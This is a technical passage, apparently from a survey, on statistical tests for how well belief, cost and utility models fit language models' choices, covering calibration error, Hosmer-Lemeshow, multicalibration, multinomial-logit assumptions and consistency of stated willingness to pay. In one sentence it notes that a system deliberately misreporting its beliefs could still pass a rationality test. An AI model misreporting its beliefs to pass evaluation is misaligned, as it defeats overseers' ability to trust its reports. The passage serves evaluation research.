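Neither the paper by Smolin and Wilder nor its supplement includes a reliability diagram or a calibration statistic. The closest evidence is a set of plots showing how often three of the language models answered yes at each level of inferred belief. The curves are shallow and noisy for weaker models and closer to a sharp cutoff for stronger ones. The plots don't compare the models' choices with the predicted probabilities.

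The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes a reliability diagram in one number, the average absolute gap between the predicted and observed shares, weighted by group size. It is easy to misread in small samples, because even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large ECE. If 100 predicted probabilities are all close to 0.5 and equal to the true probabilities, and they are sorted into ten groups of ten, the observed share in a group has a standard deviation of sqrt(0.25/10) = 0.158. Its average distance from the true value is about 0.8 times that, or 0.13. Absolute gaps cannot cancel, so the ECE is also about 0.13. With 1,000 predictions in ten groups, it would still be about 0.04.

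*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that this bias grows as the true error shrinks, so it matters most for the best-calibrated models. More data reduce the bias only if the groups get larger. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022), Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues prove that if new data are used to make the groups narrower but not larger, the measured error of a perfectly calibrated model never falls below a "noise floor" above zero. Using fewer groups lowers the floor, but a wide group can hide errors that cancel within it.

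Each of Smolin and Wilder's test sets has about 100 cases, so chance alone could explain an ECE of 0.13 on a single decision prompt if the predictions were near 0.5. If they were near 0.05 or 0.95, as they should be for a system close to a strict cutoff, chance would give only about 0.06. Pooling the 13 decisions gives about 1,300 predictions, but they are not independent, because predictions for the same case share any error in its inferred z. It would be better to rotate the test set until every case has been in it once. Each prompt would then have 500 predictions, and the ECE expected by chance for predictions near 0.5 would fall to about 0.06. The analyst can find the right baseline for any set of predictions by simulation, as with the lag-1 statistic.

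### Recalibration regression and curved errors

Another check fits a straight line to the errors. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the actual choices y on the predicted probabilities p:

logit P(y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

If the predictions are calibrated, a = 0 and b = 1. A positive a means the predictions are too low overall. A slope b below 1 means they are too extreme, a common sign of overfitting, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. For the cautious model in the table, logit(0.55) is 0.20 and logit(0.90) is 2.20, so b is about 11. *Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time* (2020) traces the method to a 1958 paper by Cox. The usual test compares the fitted line with the line a = 0, b = 1, using a likelihood-ratio statistic that exceeds 5.99 only 5 percent of the time when the model is calibrated.

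In a softmax model with two options, logit(p) is the inverse temperature times the difference in value. The slope b is therefore the factor needed to correct the inverse temperature, and a is a constant bias toward one option. The planet-game model, whose limit of 5 was too low, would have a slope above 1.

The regression has the same form as Smolin and Wilder's choice curve, which they fitted with a separate intercept and slope for each prompt. That fitting would have removed most of any straight-line miscalibration in the cases they used for it, so the test is only informative on held-out cases.

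The regression test can completely miss a curved calibration error. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions of 0.2, 100 of 0.5 and 100 of 0.8, and the system says yes 30, 30 and 90 times. The model is off by 10, 20 and 10 percentage points. But the regression gives exactly a = 0 and b = 1, because the errors sum to zero and those at 0.2 and 0.8 cancel out in the slope. Adding a squared term lets the line bend and raises the likelihood-ratio statistic from 0 to 29. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) describes a similar test called GiViTI, which replaces the straight line with a polynomial.

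Spiegelhalter's test is one of the most widely used calibration tests. It multiplies each residual by 1 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability, and adds up the results. Confident predictions therefore count most, and a prediction of 0.5 gets a weight of zero. In the example, the errors at 0.2 and 0.8 have opposite weights and cancel, and the large error at 0.5 doesn't count, so the statistic is 0.

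### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test and tests without groups

The best-known formal test, by David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow, applies a chi-square test to the groups of a reliability diagram:

C = Σ (o − e)² / (n × p̄ × (1 − p̄))

For each group, o is the observed number of yes answers, e the expected number, n the size of the group and p̄ its average prediction. The usual version has ten groups of equal size. Foster's test of the 12 prompt versions in matching pennies works the same way, but groups the answers by prompt version instead of predicted probability. In the curved example, the three groups contribute 6.25, 16 and 6.25, totaling 28.5. A calibrated model's total exceeds 7.8 in only 5 percent of data sets, so the test decisively rejects the model in this example. The 7.8 cutoff is for held-out predictions, where a test with G groups has G degrees of freedom. On the data used for fitting,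 it has G − 2.

The test worked here because its groups matched the error. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022) notes that the choice of groups determines which errors the test can detect, and that the result is often highly sensitive to small details of the grouping. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated and recommend a calibration plot with confidence intervals instead. The test can miss serious miscalibration in a small sample and reject a trivial error in a very large one, and neither the statistic nor the p-value shows the size or direction of the error.

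Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared more than 20 tests, simulating 10,000 data sets for each scenario. Some tests rejected correct models far too often. Five, including GiViTI, had about the right false-alarm rate and consistently more power than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test.

Several recent tests avoid groups. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the choices by predicted probability, multiply each residual by the next one, and average the products. This is essentially the lag-1 statistic from the matching-pennies section, with the choices ordered by prediction instead of time, so it detects predictions that are too high or too low over some range. In their simulations, the test was about as powerful as a much slower method that compares every pair of predictions.

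This test doesn't require choosing groups, but it is less sensitive. In the curved example, if the predictions vary slightly around 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the statistic averages about 1.6 and the cutoff is 1.64, so the test fails to detect the error about half the time. A test based on the running sum of the residuals, which Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend, does better. The sum climbs to 10, falls to −10 and returns to 0, so its range is at least 20, or 2.65 standard deviations of the full sum. For a calibrated model, the range averages 1.60 standard deviations and exceeds 2.5 about 5 percent of the time.

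### Adding flexibility to the belief model

Smolin and Wilder tested the fit of their model by making it more flexible and checking whether it predicted held-out answers better. They did this for all 27 combinations of language model and domain.

One extension replaced the straight line in logit(z) with connected line segments that must keep rising, which allows for curved errors that the recalibration regression misses. The other gave each case two latent numbers instead of one, since the system's answers might depend on something besides its belief about the fact. Neither extension predicted detectably better than the original model.

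The result for two latent numbers is good evidence that no second case-level factor strongly affects the answers. The result for curves is weaker evidence of calibration if the measure is concordance. A rising curve with a different shape changes the predicted probabilities but hardly changes the order of the cases, so if the new curve were much better calibrated, R² would increase but concordance would stay almost the same. The test sets are also small. With 100 cases and predictions near 0.5, a test of the overall yes rate would miss a gap of ten percentage points about half the time.

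Another check tests whether a decision contains information about the outcome that the inferred belief lacks. Yamin and colleagues prove that for a broad class of approximately rational agents, once the belief is known, the action should give no further information about the outcome. If patients whom a system chose to screen had kidney disease more often than other patients with the same inferred belief, the system would have used information that the belief leaves out. Smolin and Wilder measured this leftover association and scaled it by how common the outcome was. For highly capable models, it averaged less than 5 percent. They inferred each belief from all 16 answers, including the decision under test, which could hide some of the association. But the measure averages absolute values, so noise inflates it, as it does the ECE.

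### Different thresholds for equivalent questions

Giving each prompt its own curve improves the model's fit but hides a kind of inconsistency. If a system says yes to rules at a belief of 0.20 but accepts equivalent bets only at 0.35, the fitted model estimates two thresholds and predicts both kinds of answer well. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the estimated thresholds with those the prompts implied. The strongest system they plotted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to following its instructions, with almost no difference between framings. For the weaker ones, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, thresholds differed systematically by framing and were often higher for bets. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether this difference is irrational, since risk aversion could explain it.

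They also fitted a stricter model, in which all framings share one curve:

logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ_j))

Here τ_j is the threshold implied by the prompt, and only α and β are free. The curve was fitted to two framings and then used to predict answers in the third. For the most capable systems, predictions remained accurate, with R² between about 0.6 and 0.8, even when the test cases also came from a new domain. For less capable systems, this shared curve predicted answers much less accurately than a separate curve for each prompt.

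This is a stronger test of belief as an explanation, because the analyst can no longer adjust the curve to each wording. It also matters for interpreting stated probabilities. For the best systems, the numerical report alone captured over 90 percent of the concordance above chance that all the other answers provided. But concordance would be just as high if a system's reports ranked the patients correctly on a different scale from the one it used for decisions.

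### Beliefs that change during reasoning

The model assumes that, given z, the 16 answers to a case are independent. To see whether a system's belief also depends on its reasoning, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases per domain. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability five times after each one, which gave 750 answers per system and domain.

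About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two answers that follow the same reasoning therefore correlate at about 0.5 after controlling for the case, which one belief per case cannot explain. In a larger version with 20 pieces of reasoning per case and all 16 prompts after each, answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better, sometimes much better.

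This does little harm to the main experiment, where the system reasoned afresh before each answer, so shifts in belief during reasoning look like independent noise around the case's belief. It would matter if an analyst collected several answers after the same reasoning. With a correlation of 0.5, five such answers carry as much information about the system's average belief on the case as 1.7 independent ones, and the 25 answers to a case count as about 8. A calibration test that treated them as independent would overstate its standardized statistics by a factor of about 1.7 and reject correct models too often. The analyst could avoid this by giving each piece of reasoning its own z, drawn from a distribution around the case's belief, or by resampling whole cases when computing p-values.

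### Calibration within subgroups

The constant model in the earlier table has an ECE of zero, but its predictions are 40 points too low for rules and 40 points too high for bets. These errors cancel, as the errors for different prompt versions did in matching pennies. Overall calibration compares predictions with outcomes only among choices that received the same predicted probability, so it can't detect errors that depend on anything else.

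*Multicalibration* is a stricter requirement designed to prevent this. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to make predictions about people fairer. In one example, a lender assigns everyone in a disadvantaged group the group's average probability of repaying a loan. The predictions are calibrated for the group but unfair to members who are much more likely than average to repay. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, within every group and at every predicted value, the average true probability is close to the prediction. The groups may overlap, and the collection can be very large, for example every group that a short combination of recorded features can define.

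For a model of an AI system's choices, the groups would be kinds of situation. An analyst of the belief experiment could draw separate reliability diagrams for each framing, for patients with and without diabetes, and for early and late stages of a Werewolf game. Van Calster and colleagues similarly draw separate plots for ADNEX by menopausal status.

Multicalibration covers only the groups in the collection. Covering every possible group would mean knowing the true probability of every individual choice, which no realistic sample can provide. The amount of data that the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs grows slowly with the number of groups but very steeply as the groups get smaller or the allowed error shrinks. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. As with any local test, the analyst must also know which groups to check.

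The alternative is to search for the poorly calibrated group. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, use part of the data to train models that predict the residuals from the features of each case. They then sort the remaining cases by predicted residual and, in that order, add up the actual residuals weighted by the predicted ones. If such a group exists and the search has found it, the sum rises steeply at the start. Because the search and the test use different data, the search does not cause extra false alarms.

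They tested this on a model that predicted whether hospital patients would die within a year. Their method rejected the model in up to 100 percent of trials, more than five times as often as the other methods. The plots suggested that the model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40 percent. In their simulations, the tests that sorted cases only by predicted probability, including Hosmer-Lemeshow and one based on the recalibration regression, had the least power.

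A search needs far more data than most studies of language models collect. The hospital tests used 4,000 to 8,000 patients, while the belief experiment had about 100 test cases for each system and domain. Many tests can miss such errors even on standard data sets. Ebrahim and El-Kotory fitted a model of low birth weight that left out interactions between risk factors, and nearly every test they tried failed to reject it. With 100 cases, an analyst would do better to name a few groups in advance, starting with the three framings, since weaker systems are known to treat them differently.

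## Diagnostic decisions and inferred costs: agreement rates and tests by intervention

The belief experiment estimated how likely a disease must be before a system decides to screen for it. A rational threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Yamin and colleagues, discussed in the first section, used language models' choices to infer how much weight the models gave each kind of mistake, then tried to predict how those choices would change under a new prompt.

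Yamin and colleagues used tasks covering structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic in crying infants. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, all since superseded. For each patient, one prompt asked for the probability of illness. A separate prompt asked whether the system could make a decision and which answer it would give if it had to choose. If the system said it could not decide, they recorded a deferral.

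### Three costs and one patient

The fitted model has three costs: c_FP for a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), c_FN for a false negative (ruling out an illness that is present), and c_D for deferring. If p is the stated probability of illness, the expected losses are:

- Diagnose: c_FP × (1 − p)
- Rule out: c_FN × p
- Defer: c_D

The multinomial logit, the softmax choice rule for several options, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−expected loss). Suppose the system estimates the probability of illness at 0.30, with made-up costs of 4, 8 and 2.

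| Action | Expected loss | exp(−loss) | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 | 0.061 | 21% |
| Rule out | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 0.091 | 32% |
| Defer | 2 | 0.135 | 47% |

Deferring has the lowest expected loss here, as it does at any stated probability between 0.25 and 0.50. Ruling the illness out is best below that range, and diagnosing is best above it. The analyst infers the costs by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Under these costs, a missed illness is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a deferral is half as bad as a false alarm.

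### Agreement rates

Yamin and colleagues measure fit as the percentage of patients for whom the system chose the option with the lowest expected loss. The costs in the first column of the table come from the system's own report, and those in the other columns come from a fit to the choices made under that prompt.

| System | Self-reported costs | Baseline prompt | Own probability in prompt | True probability in prompt |
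|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

They conclude from the low values in the first column that the systems describe their own goals poorly. But the prompt asked what the relative costs should be in a clinical decision support system, not which costs the system had used. A system could answer sincerely and still use different costs in its decisions. The inferred costs also had an advantage because they were fitted to the same choices they had to match.

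GPT-5's 100 percent agreement rate shows that its choices follow cutoffs on the probability when the prompt includes one. GPT-5 may not have used the same probability when the prompt left the number out, and the baseline rate of 74.6 percent suggests that it often did not.

### Why a constant answer scores well

If a system defers on 95 of 100 patients whatever their symptoms, the fit will assign deferral a very low cost. Deferring will then be optimal for every patient, and the agreement rate will be 95 percent even though the stated probabilities played no part in the decisions. The three-cost model can match any constant answer this way. For example, if false positives have zero cost, diagnosing is always optimal.

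An agreement rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate from always predicting the most common action. If GPT-5's most common action covered 40 percent of patients, an agreement rate of 74.6 percent would mean 58 percent fewer errors than always predicting that action. If it covered 74 percent, the reduction would be only 2 percent. The agreement tables don't include this comparison rate, but Yamin and colleagues report that some systems almost always deferred under the baseline prompt, which pushed the inferred cost of deferral toward zero.

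The problem is clearest in the diabetes task, where GPT-5 with minimal reasoning agreed with its inferred costs on 98.6 percent of patients and with its self-reported costs on none. A system that gives nearly every patient the same answer would produce both numbers. When the prompt included the model's own stated probability, agreement with the inferred costs fell to 72 percent.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier paper on the same tasks and systems, supports this reading. Yamin and colleagues sorted patients into five groups by stated probability and tested whether choices shifted steadily toward actions better suited to sick patients as that probability rose. The shift was clearly positive for 9 of the 12 combinations of system and task outside diabetes, but for none of the four systems on diabetes. Yet diabetes, where choices depended least on the stated probabilities,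 had the highest average agreement between choices and inferred costs at baseline, at 87 percent, against 65 to 73 percent for the other tasks.

This also weakens a robustness check. Adding random noise to the stated probabilities, which shifted them by about 10 percent on average, changed the median inferred baseline cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent. We would expect stable ratios if the probabilities were accurate enough, but also if the choices hardly depended on them.

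If the model is correct, the expected agreement rate is each patient's highest predicted probability, averaged over all patients. This is below 100 percent because the model also predicts choices other than the best one. For the patient in the example, the predicted chance of such a choice is 53 percent.

### Predicting the effect of a new prompt

A harder test is whether the fitted model can predict choices it was not fitted to. In some prompts, Yamin and colleagues stated the three costs the system should use, and in others they supplied the true probability of illness. If a system's choices come from separate beliefs and costs, each change should affect only one of them.

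Suppose the new prompt raises the cost of deferral in the example from 2 to 6 and leaves the other two costs unchanged. Deferring now costs 6, while ruling the illness out has an expected loss of 2.4, so the model predicts that the system will switch to ruling it out and cut its expected loss by 60 percent. Yamin and colleagues made the same kind of prediction for whole sets of patients, calculating losses from the true diagnoses, and compared the predicted gain with the gain from the system's actual choices.

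| Change in prompt | Costs used in the prediction | Correlation of predicted and realized gains |
|---|---|---|
| States costs | Those in the prompt | 0.56 |
| States costs | Re-estimated from the new choices | 0.91 |
| Supplies probabilities | Baseline estimates | −0.26 |
| Supplies probabilities | Re-estimated from the new choices | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.56 between predicted and realized gains is evidence that the inferred costs and stated beliefs describe more than the data that produced them, because the prediction uses none of the choices made under the new prompt. But a correlation does not depend on scale, so it would be perfect even if every gain were half as large as predicted. Some correlation would also arise without a good model. A system that always defers has much to gain whenever a prompt assigns a high cost to deferral, which raises both the predicted and the realized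 gain. A useful comparison would be a prediction made without the stated probabilities. The reported p-value of about 4 in a billion also overstates the evidence, because its calculation assumes the points are independent, but they come from only 16 combinations of system and task.

The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the prediction uses costs estimated from the same choices whose gain it predicts. It tests whether three costs can summarize those choices, not whether the choices could have been forecast. Yamin and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the predictions at 0.56 fell short mainly because systems only partly adopted the costs in the prompt. That is plausible, since GPT-5's inferred costs moved away from the requested ones in 12.5 percent of settings at high reasoning effort and 25 percent at minimal. Estimating the new costs on half of the patients and predicting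 the gain on the other half would make this a real forecast.

The −0.26 is the most informative result because the model failed here. In the model, a better probability changes only a system's beliefs, but the inferred costs changed too. With a probability in the prompt, the systems acted as if the cost of deferral had risen relative to the costs of diagnostic errors. A new set of costs can describe the new choices fairly well (0.75), with the same reservation as for the 0.91.

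The systems could have stable goals despite the negative correlation. A system might defer because it doubts its own estimate, and a risk score in the prompt would remove that doubt. The three-cost model has no term for confidence in a probability, so this change would appear as a change in the inferred costs. To test this explanation, an analyst could supply the same score but describe it as unreliable. Whether or not the explanation is right, costs inferred from one prompt poorly predict choices under another that includes a risk score.

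### Deferral and the odds between the other options

The multinomial logit also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding or removing an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. In the example, the odds of diagnosing against ruling out are 21 to 32, or about 40 to 60, whatever the cost of deferral. Under the model, 100 such patients would therefore split 40 to 60 without a deferral option, so of the 47 who are deferred, 19 would otherwise have been diagnosed and 28 ruled out.

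A real system that tends to avoid missing illnesses might instead defer only when it would otherwise have ruled the illness out, leaving 40 diagnoses and 13 negative answers. An analyst who held the cost of a false positive at 4 would then infer a cost of about 13 for a missed illness instead of 8, even though the system's forced answers had not changed.

McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed two tests of the assumption. In one, the analyst fits the model to all the data, fits it again to the cases where the agent chose from a smaller set of options, and compares the estimates. If the assumption holds, they should differ only by chance. For a single parameter, the statistic is

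T = (b_small − b_all)² / (variance of b_small − variance of b_all)

Suppose the estimated cost of a missed illness is 8.0 with a standard error of 0.6 using all patients, and 10.5 with a standard error of 1.0 using only those on whom the system made a decision. Then T = 2.5² / (1.00 − 0.36) = 9.8. If the model were correct, T would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so the analyst would reject the model.

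Hausman and McFadden's 1981 working paper applied the test to 1,408 households that owned an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. Having no dryer resembles deferral, because the household chose neither an electric nor a gas one. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the estimated effect of operating cost almost tripled. With six parameters to compare, T was 20.9, above the 5 percent cutoff of 12.6. They warned that the rejection could be due to a failure of the assumption, a poor choice of explanatory variables, or both.

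The other test fits a nested logit, which lets similar options share unobserved influences and reduces to the multinomial logit when one parameter equals 1. This structure suits the diagnostic prompt, in which the system had to say whether it could decide before giving its answer. Both tests need enough patients for whom the system made a decision, so they will have little power when it defers on almost every patient.

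The diagnostic prompt also allows a simpler check, because the systems gave a forced answer even when they deferred. The multinomial logit assumes that patients with the same stated probability have the same odds of a positive forced answer whether or not the system deferred. If, at the same stated probability, the forced answers were mostly negative for deferred patients and mostly positive for the others, this assumption would be wrong.

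### A useless third portfolio

Buchanan and Foster directly measured whether adding an option changes the odds of choosing one existing option over another. They gave 12 language models pairs of portfolios, then added a third with a lower return and higher risk than either. Their index is 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two, so it equals 1 if the odds stay the same. Averages ranged from 0.92 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17 percent, down to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a 15-fold change.

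The index depends partly on how deterministic a system is. Gemma 4 had the highest estimated inverse temperature of the 12, with each percentage point of expected return adding 1.48 to the log-odds, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, at 0.039. If we take the average scores at face value, the useless portfolio had the same effect on Gemma 4's preference as 1.8 percentage points of return, and the same effect on Llama's as 4 points. By that measure, the portfolio affected Llama more than Gemma 4, even though Llama had the best score.

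Buchanan and Foster write that low scores go together with position bias, but the correlation between the two indices is only about 0.24 across their 12 models. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored only 0.33 despite having little position bias. Correcting for option order would therefore not be enough to make the assumption safe.

Their systems answered with a single token, without reasoning, and a portfolio that nobody should want is unlike deferral, which is often sensible. The scores therefore can't show how much deferral distorted the costs inferred from diagnoses. They do show that an analyst should test the assumption for each system, even though the softmax formula that produces each token satisfies it exactly within a single prompt.

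### Information that the stated probability leaves out

The three-cost model also treats the stated probability as the belief behind the choice. If it is, the choice should add no information about whether the patient is ill beyond what the stated probability gives. Smolin and Wilder checked this condition for the beliefs they inferred.

In their earlier paper, Yamin and colleagues tested this with 200 patients per task and five repetitions of each. They estimated conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the choice gives about the illness once the stated probability is known. It was above zero for all 16 combinations of system and task, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove it.

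To see how much this mattered, they trained one predictor of illness on the stated probability alone and another on both the probability and the choice. Adding the choice cut the squared error by an average of about 5 percent for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1, 6 percent for GPT-5 at minimal effort, and 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The largest cut was about 30 percent, for Llama on diabetes. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. The stated probability is therefore a usable but incomplete summary of the belief behind a choice for most of these systems.

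Noise in the reports may explain part of the gap. When the same system answered the same probability question repeatedly, its answers had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If a system acts on a steady belief but reports it with that much error, its choices will contain information that any single report misses. Averaging several reports before the test would show how much of the gap remains.

Passing the test would also prove little by itself. An agent that acts at random and reports random probabilities passes, and so does one that always defers. Yamin and colleagues therefore pair it with the test of whether choices shift with the stated probability. They prove that if an agent passes both, its choices are indistinguishable from those of some approximately rational agent that holds the stated belief. A system that deliberately misreported its beliefs skillfully enough could still pass.

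## Willingness to pay: one test of overall fit against many local tests

The diagnostic model had to explain every decision with three costs. Many other goal-based models give each outcome its own utility, so one fit can have more than a hundred parameters. Researchers often judge these models by held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly. Lack-of-fit tests are stricter, and in studies from 2026, utility models of language models failed them despite high held-out accuracy.

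### Ranking outcomes from pairwise choices

Several later studies use a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked language models which of two they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times in each order. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome is a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

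P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / sqrt(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Like a softmax choice rule, the formula gives the probability of each choice, but its noise can differ between outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues measured fit by holding out some pairs and counting how often the fitted utilities favored the option the language model usually chose. This accuracy rose with model size, and they concluded that larger models have more coherent values.

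Like the concordance index, held-out accuracy can be high even when the predicted probabilities are wrong. A predicted probability of 0.55 counts as correct whether the system chose that option in 11 of 20 answers or in all 20. Accuracy also depends on which pairs the analyst holds out. Most people would prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, so predicting that choice correctly is weak evidence of accuracy on closer choices.

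Averaging over the two orders of the options can also hide misfit. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because GPT-4o always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. They also found that averaging over orders raised held-out accuracy. Their interpretation is plausible for close choices, but the averaged probability of 0.5 is wrong for each order, as it was for Gemma 4 in matching pennies.

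### High utility without better work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied this method to seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. Three of their four types of outcome were lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth was political policies. They held out 5 percent of the pairs in each of the 28 fits, and accuracy on those pairs averaged 0.944 and was never below 0.889.

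Some of this accuracy probably came from easy comparisons. In the three domains about saving lives, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved within each religion, country or species, so a rule that always preferred to save more lives might also have scored well. The policy domain had no such numbers, and its average accuracy was the lowest of the four, although still 0.921.

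The second part of the study tested whether a language model writes better when success would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, the same model wrote two entries, one for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

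More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In the rest, the entry written for the high-utility outcome won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of system and task showed a reliable advantage, and the win rate did not rise with the utility gap.

The judges could detect better writing. When the prompt urged the system to make a strong effort, its entry won 76.8 percent of the time against one written without the urging. The promised outcome could affect quality too. Entries written for a harmful outcome won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no outcome attached. So the fitted utilities predicted more choices of the same kind but not how well the systems wrote. This experiment cannot rule out that a system cared about the outcomes but doubted that the sponsor would pay.

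*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related gap in games. It used preferences fitted to elicitation questions to predict choices in the final round, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual choices most consistently in how much money the systems earned for themselves.

### Asking for dollar amounts

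*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests a different use of utilities. Some software agents give a language model a person's description of their preferences, ask how much that person would pay for something, and use the answers to choose for them. This works only if the answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

The researchers asked two kinds of question. An item question asked for the most the person would pay for one item. A comparison question gave two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. The model they tested assumes that an offer is worth the item's utility minus its price:

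U(offer) = U(item) − price

Suppose, for example, that a language model's average answers imply that a traveler would pay at most $300 for a slow flight and $400 for a fast one. If the slow flight costs $250 and the fast one $370, the slow flight leaves the traveler $50 better off and the fast one only $30. The fast flight would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. But when asked to compare the two offers directly, the language model answers that the fast flight could cost $10 more and still be equally attractive.

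No pair of utilities can reproduce all three answers. The best compromise is $290 for the slow flight and $410 for the fast one. These values imply that the offers are equally good, since each leaves the traveler $40 better off, and all three answers are then wrong by $10. Ford and colleagues summarize this error with the statistic T, the smallest root mean squared error that any utilities can reach:

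T = minimum over U of sqrt((1/Q) × Σ (average answer − answer implied by U)²)

Q is the number of questions. In the example, T = sqrt((100 + 100 + 100)/3) = $10.

### Persistent error, noise and the bootstrap

A language model's answers vary between calls, so T is above zero even for a perfectly consistent system. Ford and colleagues split each answer into three parts: the value implied by the best-fitting utilities, a persistent discrepancy δ, and random noise that averages zero. If every answer has the same variance σ² and each question gets n calls, then

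E[T²] = ((Q − r)/Q) × σ²/n + (1/Q) × Σ δ²

where r is the number of utilities that the data can determine separately. The first term is noise, and it shrinks as the analyst makes more calls. The second is persistent error, which extra calls do not reduce. The factor (Q − r)/Q appears because the fitted utilities absorb some of the noise. In the flight example, Q is 3 and r is 2. With 15 calls per question and a standard deviation of $20, noise alone would give a T of about $3.

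Ford and colleagues used a bootstrap, which simulates new data by resampling the real data, to find out how large T could be by chance. For each question, they subtracted the average of the 15 answers from each answer, leaving only the noise. They drew 15 of these noise values with replacement and added each to the answer implied by the fitted utilities, which simulated a consistent system with realistic noise. They then refitted the utilities and recalculated T, repeating this 2,000 times to get a p-value.

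The refitting matters because the real T is also calculated after fitting. Without refitting, the simulated values of T would be too large, and the test would miss real misfit. The bootstrap has a small bias in the opposite direction. Resampling from only 15 centered answers understates their variance by one fifteenth, which makes the simulated values of T about 3 percent too small. This could affect borderline results but not very small p-values.

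### Results of the global test

The study covered 19 flights, 21 apartments and 3 hotel rooms. For each domain, Ford and colleagues wrote three descriptions of a person's preferences, such as wanting a short trip or a low rent, which gave nine groups of questions. They tested six language models in July 2026, asking each one 300 questions 15 times. Because each model had nine groups, they rejected consistency in a group only if p was at most 0.05/9, or 0.0056.

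The table shows T as a percentage of the average listed price, averaged over the three groups in each domain.

| System | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Groups rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 9 of 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 | 9 of 9 |
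| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 | 4 of 9 |

Every item has its own free utility, so a poor formula relating utility to features such as travel time cannot have caused these rejections. One possible cause is the assumption that utility falls dollar for dollar with price. For example, a person with a fixed budget might not be willing to trade price for quality at a constant rate, as this assumption requires.

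A hotel group had 23 questions and only three utilities to fit them, whereas a flight group had 38 questions and 19 utilities. With fewer utilities per question, the hotel fit is less able to accommodate inconsistent answers, so the larger errors for hotels do not show that language models understand hotels less well.

### Qwen's large errors and few rejections

Qwen had the largest errors for flights and hotels but the fewest rejections. The test rejected consistency in all three of Qwen's hotel groups, one flight group and no apartment groups. Noisy answers could explain why there were so few rejections, because they increase the simulated values of T along with the real one.

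The p-values show that Qwen's answers were much noisier than Claude's. In the apartment group with a renter who mainly wanted low rent, Claude's T was $28, and fewer than one in a thousand simulations reached it. Qwen's T was $67, but 38 percent of the simulations based on its noise produced a T at least that large. Both systems answered the same questions the same number of times, so the difference between their simulations can only come from the noise.

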